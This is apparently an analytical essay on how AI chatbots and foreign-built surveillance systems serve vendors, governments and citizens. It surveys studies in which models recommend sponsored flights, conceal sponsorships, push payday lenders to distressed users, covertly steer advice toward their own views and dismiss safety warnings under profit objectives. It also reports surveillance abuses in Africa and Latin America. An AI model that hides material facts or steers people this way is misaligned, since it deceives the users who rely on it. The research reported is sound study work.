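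Continued access to the global ChatGPT is probably the best safeguard for people in the UAE, because they can compare its answers with what officials tell them. Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, since people can remove a model's restrictions or run an open one on a phone. That may be right for a determined dissident, but these workarounds are less useful to someone who has no reason to suspect that an answer is slanted.

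### Which promises can an outsider check?

Outsiders can most easily check the promises about ChatGPT itself. Anyone could ask it the same question in Dubai and in Dublin and compare the replies. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If replies in one city regularly omitted a subject without notice, either OpenAI would have broken its promise or the model would have failed to follow it. A shift in the balance of facts would be harder to establish, because the testers would first have to agree on what counts as a balanced answer.

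Outsiders can also inspect the written rules. OpenAI keeps a public record of changes to the Model Spec, so critics can see when the company weakens a promise. It has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it will report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in the system cards it publishes about its models. Each company decides what to test and publish. Independent experiments are needed to establish whether models keep to these rankings when the parties' interests conflict.

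OpenAI's promise about system messages is harder to verify. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other developers keep theirs private. If a chatbot's answers were slanted, an outsider could infer that its system message was responsible, but couldn't rule out training as the cause.

The bans on persecution and mass surveillance protect the most people and are the hardest to check. A security agency might have a model summarise thousands of private messages, and each request could look like routine office work. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for violations. How much of a government's use it can see will depend on the contract, and journalists and the people in the messages would see none of it.

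A researcher also can't compare a government chatbot's answers with the global version's without an official's login. The permit project's system already links each assessment to a rule. Abu Dhabi could make the project more open by sharing these links with applicants, who could then check whether the assessments describe the rules accurately.

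## When interests conflict in experiments, whom do models serve?

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, a ministry that deploys a chatbot outranks the citizens who use it, but the chatbot shouldn't mislead those citizens on the ministry's behalf. Researchers have recently begun to test what models do when serving the deploying organisation means treating somebody else badly. Most experiments involve shopping, where it is fairly easy to tell which option is better for the customer.

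### The sponsored flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they told each model that the company earned extra commission from certain airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour those airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at about twice the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

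Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

A model that recommends the more expensive flight may be working properly, since the booking company is its operator and many human sales assistants would do the same. The models' omissions are harder to defend. In a second experiment, the customer had already picked an unsponsored airline, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored one. When they did, they concealed the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average and the price 21 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight. Claude 4.5 Opus protected customers better than most models in the first experiment, yet concealed the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of these replies, so a good result on one kind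 of conflict doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

The worst results came when a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Wu and colleagues had told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". This left the models free not to mention the loans. Nine of the ten tested still recommended the lenders in at least 60 percent of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

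The models also inferred how well off customers were from details such as their jobs and treated richer and poorer ones differently, which a public office would struggle to justify. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of richer customers and 49 percent of poorer ones. Some models did the reverse in the second experiment. With reasoning switched on, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the more expensive alternative to 53 percent of poorer customers and 31 percent of richer ones.

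### Does a higher bid buy more?

In a menu auction, the decision-maker responds to the size of the offers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiments on twelve models and tested whether one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also responds this way. It varied the booking site's commission and the customer's wealth, with 100 trials for each combination. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most five percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

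This model therefore behaved very little like Bernheim and Whinston's decision-maker, which makes sense because nobody pays the model. A sponsor pays for a line in the system prompt, and the company that writes the prompt keeps the commission, so the company is the agent where money is concerned. Sponsors bid before the conversation starts, without the customer present.

### What a customer can do about it

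Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight. Ten of the models have open weights, and the other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| Request added by the customer | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
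| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request combines the table with an instruction about which flight to choose. That instruction achieves most of the effect without the table, though the paper's title credits the table. The experiment mainly shows that models follow instructions from customers who know exactly what they want. The sponsor can influence customers who don't, and people who ask for advice are often in that group.

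A general instruction to be loyal had much less effect. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer, sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 percent. Wu and colleagues had given newer models a similar instruction to put the customer first, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90 percent of trials anyway. A ministry that wants a chatbot to help claimants would probably do better to write "list every benefit this person may qualify for" than "act in the claimant's interest".

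The payday result held up in the replication. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The count includes replies that warned against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that these made up less than 2 percent. Maier and colleagues argue that better-informed users can't fix this problem, because a person in distress is in no position to compare offers. That may well be right, but they tested the added requests only on flights, so a borrower who asked for a table of loan costs might get one.

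The percentages in these studies depend considerably on how researchers grade the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 answers, and the models classed 47, 65 and 71 percent of them as sponsored recommendations. Their first attempt put sponsorship concealment at 3 percent, against about 96 percent in the original paper, because the grading model wrongly counted mentions of sponsors in the chatbot's private reasoning as disclosure to the customer. The drop in sponsored recommendations after a request for a table was about the same under all three graders, so the comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the absolute levels.

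Chatbots can persuade real people to choose sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, with a fifth of the books secretly marked as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books. However, the participants it persuaded were not significantly more likely to give up their book for a dollar, so on that measure the choice did them little harm.

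Paid content can also reach a model without the operator's knowledge. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that supply tools to AI agents and found evidence of advertising on 0.57 percent of them. That is rare, though servers behind a login might also carry ads. Only 9.3 percent of the ads were explicitly labelled. If a procurement official's agent looked up suppliers through such a server, an unlabelled ad could put a supplier on the official's shortlist.

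### Roles and questions

Besides naming sponsors, a system prompt tells the model whom it is working for. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) as an experiment that varies the party for whom a shopping agent acts. Wadi and Ma conclude that the role assigned to the model can itself bias it towards sponsored products. If the same holds for a benefits chatbot, telling it "you work for the ministry" rather than "you help claimants" would change more than its tone, although a shopping experiment can't show by how much.

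Li's own experiment examined the questions an assistant asks before recommending a product. In each of 40 test cases, one model asked a simulated shopper a single question, and a second model, which was given no information about a sponsor, used the answer to choose between two products. Li then instructed the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. The second model chose the sponsored product in 70 percent of cases, up from 40 percent. When Li used a milder instruction, mentioning the platform's interest but telling the first model to stay helpful, none of the choices changed.

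Li invented the products and the shoppers' preferences and built every case on the same template, so the size of the effect means little outside the experiment, but the mechanism is still worth knowing about. A grading model checked 20 of the manipulated conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers, even though five were clearly poor choices by Li's scoring. When it had to assess coverage, the same model identified the one-sided questions in all 20 cases. If a benefits chatbot asked about income but never about the cost of a disability, each decision would follow correctly from the claimant's answers, and an official who checked decisions only against those answers would find no fault.

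### Profit, efficiency and people outside the conversation

The shopper in these experiments talks to the model. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) offers a closer match for a fraud screen, because the people at risk never see what the model writes.

Eight models reviewed documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts gave the model no objective. Others made profit its primary objective and warned it against both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. Each model was tested 50 times on every combination of three documents and three prompt versions, for a total of 3,600 trials.

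With the profit objective, recommendations to inform the company's board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, and the share of replies that dismissed the warning rose by 6.8 percentage points. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 percent of their reasoning but rated the same facts as less severe. The effect varied widely between vendors. Dismissals rose by more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

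A ministry is unlikely to ask for profit, but it may well ask for efficiency. In a follow-up with four models, the instruction to maximise efficiency raised dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than profit did (8.3). A safety objective had almost no effect. According to So, the shift is due to the direction of the objective, but "reasonable diligence" and a stakeholder objective also raised dismissals by about 6 points, just short of statistical significance. Almost any general management objective may make these models a little less cautious.

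The documents were deliberately borderline, so a model that dismissed a warning wasn't necessarily wrong. A board that is told of three-quarters of all borderline cases may be hearing too much. The practical problem for a host state is that one sentence about efficiency, written without safety in mind, can change how many cases reach a human.

### The model's own opinion

The vendor can influence a model's advice without instructing it, because training leaves the model with opinions. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, on subjects from student debt to software design. They first established each model's own position by forcing it to choose a side several times. Then, in new conversations, they had the model either argue for a given side or help a user who was leaning one way think the question through.

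All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, but they differed when the user wanted help. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with the user's view, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. Those two look the same to a user, but when Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent.

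Across all the subjects, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's view 46 percent of the time when the model's own position opposed it, and 16 percent when the model agreed with the user. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model didn't present any view as its own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The gap between 46 and 16 percent is stronger evidence for their case than the 85 percent figure. That figure seems to reflect wording more than candour, because by the same measure models were "disclosing" a view in 99 percent of replies when they were simply arguing the side they had been given.

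The researchers also examined the internal activity of the three open-weight models. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could identify the side Ministral itself favored with 88 percent accuracy, against 53 percent for a baseline. When the researchers shifted that activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models. A ministry that adopts a foreign model therefore also adopts its opinions, which won't appear in any instruction.

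A model's opinion can shift when its own vendor is mentioned. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models read a social media post tagged with an AI company's name. They then estimated the chance that large language models would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Some models gave higher estimates when the tag named their own developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gave an estimate about 3.9 percent lower when the tag named Google. The effects are small and few ministries will ask this question, but an official might well ask a chatbot whether to renew its vendor's contract.

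### Does a model carry its home state's politics?

A vendor's home state may have its own views on what people should read. A user knows that something is missing when a model refuses a political question, but gets no warning when it omits information from an answer. Only someone who already knows the facts will notice a false statement. Researchers have mostly counted refusals, which are the easiest of the three to detect and probably the least harmful.

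*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides the clearest result on refusals, comparing Chinese and American models. For the same kind of political activity, the Chinese models refused about 62 percentage points more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country. This estimate controls for topic and for how much the request might help people act together. Overall refusal rates would have been misleading, because the Chinese models as a group showed no clear tendency to single out political requests in general.

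This pattern serves the home state far more than a foreign host state. A government in Africa or Latin America that used such a model might find that it refuses few questions about that country's own politics. The country's citizens would lose most on subjects where both states have interests, such as a Chinese loan for a port.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (PNAS Nexus), Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and when they did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. Shorter answers don't prove omission, but together with the errors they suggest that counting refusals alone misses part of the problem.

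The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This agrees with Pan and Xu's finding. However, the centre is part of the US government, and DeepSeek's main competitors are American. It also tested only for Chinese narratives, and a host state choosing between the two countries' products would want to know how often each model repeats the US government's narratives too.

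### Language or developer?

When a model gives a slanted answer in Chinese, the slant may come from the developer or from the Chinese text in the training data. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models remained more restrictive than the other models when the questions were in English, which points to the developers and the rules they work under.

But the language of a question also affects the answer. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state media in openly available training data. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. To check the cause, the researchers trained an open-weight model further on state media, and its answers became more favourable too. Across countries, they also found that models tended to give more favourable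 answers about governments in the languages of places with less press freedom.

A government can therefore influence a foreign vendor's model by controlling what its own press publishes, without paying or contacting the vendor. A host state that controls its press may find that an imported chatbot already favors it in the national language, even if neither the state nor the vendor asked for this.

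The two influences can also combine. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures bias towards politicians, countries and companies, and finds that the language of the question changes the size of a bias but not its direction. If that holds generally, testing a model only in English would show the direction of its biases but could give a badly wrong estimate of their size in other languages.

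Refusals follow a less clear pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examines refusals to answer questions about political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, as one would expect if their developers were mainly worried about a domestic audience. But DeepSeek, the Chinese model Qwen and the French model Mistral all refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Those results are hard to attribute to a home state's influence. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the politician.

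Western systems also restrict political subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked OpenAI's products from July to September 2025 and recorded refusal rates of 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. It lists China's one-child policy and anti-graft purge among the sensitive topics for OpenAI's moderation tool, and it also lists the purge for DeepSeek in Chinese. OpenAI has no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government, so it seems more likely that a filter aimed at something else, such as descriptions of violence, caught these topics. The effect on a citizen who gets no answer is equally bad in both cases, but a ministry could ask OpenAI to correct a clumsy filter, whereas a Chinese vendor may not be legally able to change its rules.

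Running the model locally removes only some of these restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025) tests DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, for censorship by generating 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each sensitive topic. A host state that runs R1 on its own computers avoids any filters on DeepSeek's website, but it still gets any restrictions the developer trained into the weights. The state can try to remove those with further training if it knows what to look for.

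### From shoppers to claimants

The most encouraging result in these experiments, the effect of a thirty-token request, transfers worst to state systems. A shopper can add a sentence to the prompt, but a claimant whose file goes through a fraud screen has no prompt to add it to, and under OpenAI's rules a request in her letter wouldn't count as an instruction. A caseworker could make the request for her, such as by asking for the evidence on both sides before any recommendation, but this helps only if the caseworker has the time and wants to hear the answer.

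Wu and colleagues point out that a company has a reason not to push its own interests too far, since annoyed customers may leave. A benefits office doesn't face that risk, so the shopping experiments may understate how far such an operator would go. But the experiments were designed so that the sponsored flight was worse for the customer, while a ministry's instruction to check claims carefully may be good for most citizens.

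The findings about particular models will date quickly, and several models in Wu and colleagues' study were already old when it appeared, but the differences between models are likely to matter for longer. In almost every experiment, pressure that substantially changed the behaviour of one vendor's model had little effect on another's, so a ministry can't rely on results for "AI" in general and has to test the model it is buying.

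None of these studies puts a vendor, a ministry and a claimant into one scenario. The closest is So, which includes a company, a model and workers who aren't in the conversation, but no separate vendor with its own interest. A ministry could build this test from old benefit files whose correct outcome it already knows. It would have the model answer caseworkers' questions, with instructions to aim for efficiency in some versions and correct payment in others. In some versions, the vendor would also gain from every extra check. Comparing how many people were wrongly refused in each version would show how much each party's influence harms claimants.

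## Whom did foreign-built city surveillance systems serve?

Governments in Africa and Latin America have used Chinese-built surveillance systems for about fifteen years, long enough to see who got what they wanted. The vendors call these systems "safe cities" or "smart cities". Each one involves a vendor, the government that buys the system, the vendor's home state (which often lends the money), and the many people who pass the cameras.

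### What a safe city contains

A "safe city" system uses cameras, sometimes thousands, many able to recognise faces or read number plates. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent research, explains that the cameras send this information, tagged with its location, to a command centre in real time. Software can then compare the faces and plates with a watch list and alert an officer to a likely match. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, also sells crowd monitoring, noise detection and social media monitoring under the "safe city" label, according to CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a study by a Washington think tank.

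The same facial recognition software can find a car thief or a protest organiser, depending on whose face is on the watchlist. The vendor builds nearly everything else in the system, but the police or the intelligence service normally decide who goes on the list. The system can therefore work as its designers intended and still serve a ruler better than it serves the city's residents.

The package also includes services and loans. Wairagala Wakabi, who runs the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, told the civil society alliance CIVICUS (2026) that Chinese companies typically supply training and continuing technical support with the equipment. Loans from state-linked banks make the purchase affordable at first, but the buyer then depends on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives an example of the usual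 terms. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, might lend $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or its rival ZTE builds and services.

Under such a loan, the vendor gets a large sale and years of service work. The vendor's home state gets exports, interest and a foothold, since CSIS expects the cost of replacing the equipment to lock buyers in. The host government gets the system now and pays for most of it later, perhaps after the ministers who signed have left office. Citizens repay the loan through their taxes and are supposed to get less crime.

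### Eleven African countries

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa* is the broadest study of these systems. Wakabi edited it with the researcher Tony Roberts, and the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, published it in March 2026. Members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics, studied Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They searched public accounts for spending on the systems, and court records for signs that the cameras had helped to convict anyone.

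The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. The true total must be higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

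Mauritius stands out for its spending per person. It has about 1.3 million people and spent roughly $350 on each, while Nigeria spent about $2. Mauritius has also long been one of Africa's more democratic countries, which makes it hard to attribute all this spending to dictators' fear of their people.

Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* reports about 10,000 smart cameras in Nigeria and 35,542 across the ten countries for which the researchers had figures. Nigeria's $470 million comes to about $47,000 per camera. A street camera costs far less, so most of the money presumably went on networks, software, buildings and service, which also make a buyer dependent on its vendor.

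The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, and the court records showed few prosecutions based on footage. This doesn't prove the cameras are useless. A detective may use footage to find a suspect and then rely on a confession in court, and nobody seems to have compared similar districts with and without cameras. But a government that had spent hundreds of millions to reduce crime would have good reason to find out whether the cameras had worked.

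The evidence of political use varies in strength. In Mozambique, researchers found cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated, but those places may also have more crime, so location alone doesn't show why the cameras were put there. Wakabi told CIVICUS that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify protesters and opposition leaders, even after a protest has ended. Inter Press Service reports only that critics fear such use in Zimbabwe. Fear alone may be enough to serve a government that wants to prevent protests. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the chapter on Algeria, argues that the possibility of being identified keeps people at home, even where nobody can trace an arrest to a camera.

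According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, none of the 11 governments assessed the risks to human rights before installing its system, and almost none had a dedicated law on public cameras or facial recognition. Digital rights campaigners wrote the study it covers, and they probably looked harder for abuse than for benefits such as finding lost children on camera. That bias matters less for the finding about risk assessments, because a government that had done one could produce it.

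### Nairobi

Kenya bought its system after the Somali militant group al-Shabab attacked the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi in 2013. According to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (Jili, 2022), the system was the first Chinese safe city in Africa. In 2014 it connected 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance devices across the city to a police command centre, which supports 195 police stations and over 9,000 officers. The government chose Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, to operate and maintain the cameras.

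Huawei claims that crime in the areas its system covers fell by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015. CSIS compared this claim with figures from Kenya's National Police Service, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the other city with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras arrived.

The two sets of figures could both be right if the cameras covered only part of each city. Suppose the covered districts had a third of Nairobi's crime. A 46 percent fall there, with no change elsewhere, would lower the city's total by only about 15 percent. Under the same assumption, crime in the rest of Mombasa would have had to rise by more than 23 percent to produce an overall increase. In that case, the cameras might mostly have moved crime to areas they didn't cover. Reported crime can also rise because a new command centre records more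 of it. Jili concludes that the available data are too limited to establish what the system achieved.

Huawei made an even bolder claim in a presentation that CSIS examined. It claimed that citizen satisfaction in an unnamed "XX Safe City" rose from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. No one can check this figure without knowing which city it refers to. A ministry that relies on its vendor to measure results will have trouble knowing whether it got what it paid for, even if it sincerely wants to reduce crime.

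CMS also reports that Kenyan authorities monitored activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025 and that some of those activists were later abducted, but it doesn't say that Huawei's cameras were used to find them. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It*, based partly on interviews with 31 young activists, describes unlawful surveillance, enforced disappearances and state-linked online harassment in the same period. The cameras' role remains uncertain because governments with several ways to find someone rarely disclose which one they used.

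### Huawei's technicians in Uganda and Zambia

The most detailed account of vendor staff helping a government against its opponents comes from Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), who investigated Huawei's work in Africa for The Wall Street Journal. In Uganda, police officers wanted to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become an opposition politician. They tried for several days with spyware modelled on an Israeli product but couldn't get in. Senior security officials told the Journal that the officers then asked Huawei technicians who worked in the same building for help. The technicians got into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The police learned that he planned to bring 11 lawmakers on stage at a concert and arrested dozens of people at the venue.

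In Zambia, officials said Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 staff at a data centre that housed the government's cybercrime unit. When the president's office wanted to find bloggers who ran a critical news site, two Huawei experts reportedly located their phones and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest them.

Parkinson and colleagues found no evidence of spying by or for Beijing in Africa, or that Huawei's executives in China knew of, directed or approved these operations. They also did not find that anything particular to Huawei's network technology had made the operations possible. The technicians contributed their skill, which they used with other companies' spyware.

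Huawei denied the story, saying it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work and that its code of conduct forbids it. A spokesman for Uganda's president called the claim totally false, a Zambian government spokeswoman called the article malicious, and China's embassy in Kampala dismissed it as fake news, according to AFP's *Uganda, Zambia deny Huawei helped spy on political opponents* (2019).

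The Zambian denial is the hardest to believe. Four months earlier, the ruling party had announced on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down the bloggers, and its spokesman confirmed on the record to the Journal that Huawei helped the regulator pursue people who spread "fake news". The Ugandan account relies more on unnamed officials, though the reporters also saw screenshots of Wine's messages and internal police documents that named the engineers. Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies, but did not confirm what they did.

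If the officials told the truth and headquarters didn't know, this was a case of hidden action inside the vendor. Huawei's written rules were against such help, but the technicians worked in the customer's offices, where refusing a request would have been awkward. A contract that regulated only the software would not have covered this help, because it came from employees.

### Ecuador's emergency line

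Ecuador's system, ECU-911, began as a way to handle emergencies. Ecuador signed the deal in February 2011 without public bidding, after Chinese military attachés helped arrange it. In the New York Times investigation *Made in China, Exported to the World*, Mozur, Kessel and Chan (2019) found that the cameras' footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating opponents of then-president Rafael Correa. In The Verge's retelling, *Ecuador's intelligence agency caught monitoring public video feeds*, a reporter visiting the agency's bunker turned what he took for a dimmer switch, and a frosted window cleared to reveal agents watching the police feeds.

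Ecuador's ECU-911 system helped people in at least one disaster, and so did having the vendor's engineers nearby. *Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability*, a favourable account, reports that after the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of April 2016, staff of CEIEC, the Chinese state company that built the system with Huawei, reached the command centre in Quito within ten minutes and restored communications half an hour later.

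The same account credits the system with raising Ecuador from 11th to 4th in a regional security ranking between 2011 and 2015. The murder rate fell by more than half between 2011 and 2017, but by 2023 it was several times higher than in 2017, with the cameras still in place. Gangs and the cocaine trade probably explain far more of both changes than the cameras do. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) also mentions that Ecuador had too few cameras and too few people to watch them. Police can't follow every mugging with so few, but an intelligence service interested in a few dozen people needs far fewer screens.

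### Venezuela's fatherland card

In Venezuela, the Chinese vendor ZTE helped build the system behind the "fatherland card", an identity card that affects citizens much more directly than a camera does, because the government has linked it to food, medicine and pensions. Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2018), that as many as 18 million people had the card by then. Venezuela hired ZTE in 2017, as part of a $70 million national security programme, to build the card's database and a mobile payment system, and about a dozen ZTE developers worked inside the state telecoms company.

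According to employees and screenshots, the database held people's incomes, medical histories, party membership and whether they had voted. A 76-year-old diabetic told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him insulin because he hadn't enrolled. Before the May 2018 election, officials urged cardholders to be grateful for the card's benefits and to scan it at kiosks near polling stations.

According to current and former employees, the database recorded whether people had voted but not how. However, one organiser of food handouts said managers had instructed her to tell recipients the government would find out how they had voted. The threat didn't depend on working technology, because people knew a large database existed and couldn't inspect it.

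The head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit told Reuters that the company had no role in how the government collected or used the data. "We don't support the government," he said. "We are just developing our market." Both statements may be sincere, but a vendor can help a ruler stay in power without wanting him to, by selling him the means and leaving their use to him. On ECU-911, Huawei took much the same position as ZTE.

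### Did China push or did the buyers pull?

One explanation of these sales is that China wants exports and influence, so its banks lend the money, its embassies make the introductions and its companies deliver the systems. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* describes the projects as part of the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. An official from the Chinese embassy in Uganda accompanied Ugandan police officers to Beijing and then to Huawei's headquarters.

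The finance supports this explanation only in part.

| Country | Main vendor | Reported value | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador (ECU-911) | CEIEC and Huawei | Over $200 million | Chinese loans, with oil in exchange |
| Zambia (first phase of a wider digital programme) | Huawei | $440 million | Mostly China Eximbank |
| Uganda (police cameras) | Huawei | $126 million | Mostly a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered |
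| Venezuela (database and payments) | ZTE | Part of $70 million | Partly a joint Venezuelan-Chinese fund |

Uganda bought a Chinese system mostly with money borrowed from Standard Chartered, a British bank, not a Chinese state bank. This suggests that Uganda wanted the system for its own reasons.

The best statistical evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues. They find that China is much more likely than other countries to export facial recognition, and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China. They find no similar bias toward these governments in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. In earlier work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman attributed part of China's strength to contracts with its own police, which gave companies large amounts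 of data to improve their software.

Autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese surveillance technology in years of domestic unrest. Chinese vendors don't cause the unrest, so the timing suggests that frightened governments seek out the technology. The study that found this pattern is nevertheless usually read as evidence of a push from China. The purchases also coincide with declining democratic institutions, though a government that is already becoming more repressive would buy cameras and weaken the courts at about the same time.

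The political scientist Sheena Greitens puts more weight on the buyers. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), she argues that China's ambitions and its companies' market power matter, but so do conditions in the buying countries, including crime that local governments struggle to control. This fits data from CSIS, which found 73 Huawei safe-city agreements in 52 countries. A country's income predicted adoption about as well as its freedom rating did. Forty-four percent of the agreements were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates "partly free", a group that made up about 30 percent of all countries in 2018. Another 27 percent were in countries rated "not free", which made up about 25 percent. Huawei's customers were therefore disproportionately partly free countries, where governments hold contested elections and might lose them,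 while the harshest regimes were hardly overrepresented.

In *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019), Iginio Gagliardone, who studies media and technology in Africa, argues that Chinese loans and companies have mostly helped African governments carry out their own plans, and he objects to accounts that treat those governments as passive recipients. The results therefore range from tight state control in Ethiopia to a much more open market in Kenya. In *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), DFRLab likewise criticizes researchers for studying the supplier's motives far more than the buyer's.

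The individual cases mostly support Gagliardone. Hugo Chávez sent officials to Shenzhen in 2008 to learn about identity cards, and Uganda's president told his police chief to approach the Chinese government. Kenya combined Huawei's cameras with face recognition from Hikvision and, at Mombasa's airport, a Japanese system that came with Japanese aid. More recently, Malawi's communications regulator recommended AI cameras for the city of Blantyre (Whitehead, 2026, *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*).

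But sellers also influence what buyers want. Venezuelan officials went to Shenzhen for a card that would identify people and learned there how such a card could also track them. One member of the delegation told Reuters that what they saw "changed everything". Huawei executives advised the Ugandans to study Algeria's surveillance system, according to officials who were present, although Huawei says it never sold a safe city system there. Buyer demand and seller promotion mattered in each case, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

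### Suppliers from other countries

China dominates the sale of complete city systems in Africa, but governments buy other kinds of surveillance from many places. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts and Oladapo, 2023) covers Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. These five governments together spend at least $1 billion a year on contracts with companies in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel, according to the institute's announcement, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). This doesn't conflict with the $2 billion in the 2026 study, because the $1 billion is an annual figure for digital surveillance in general, while the 2026 study counts only cameras and related systems in public places.

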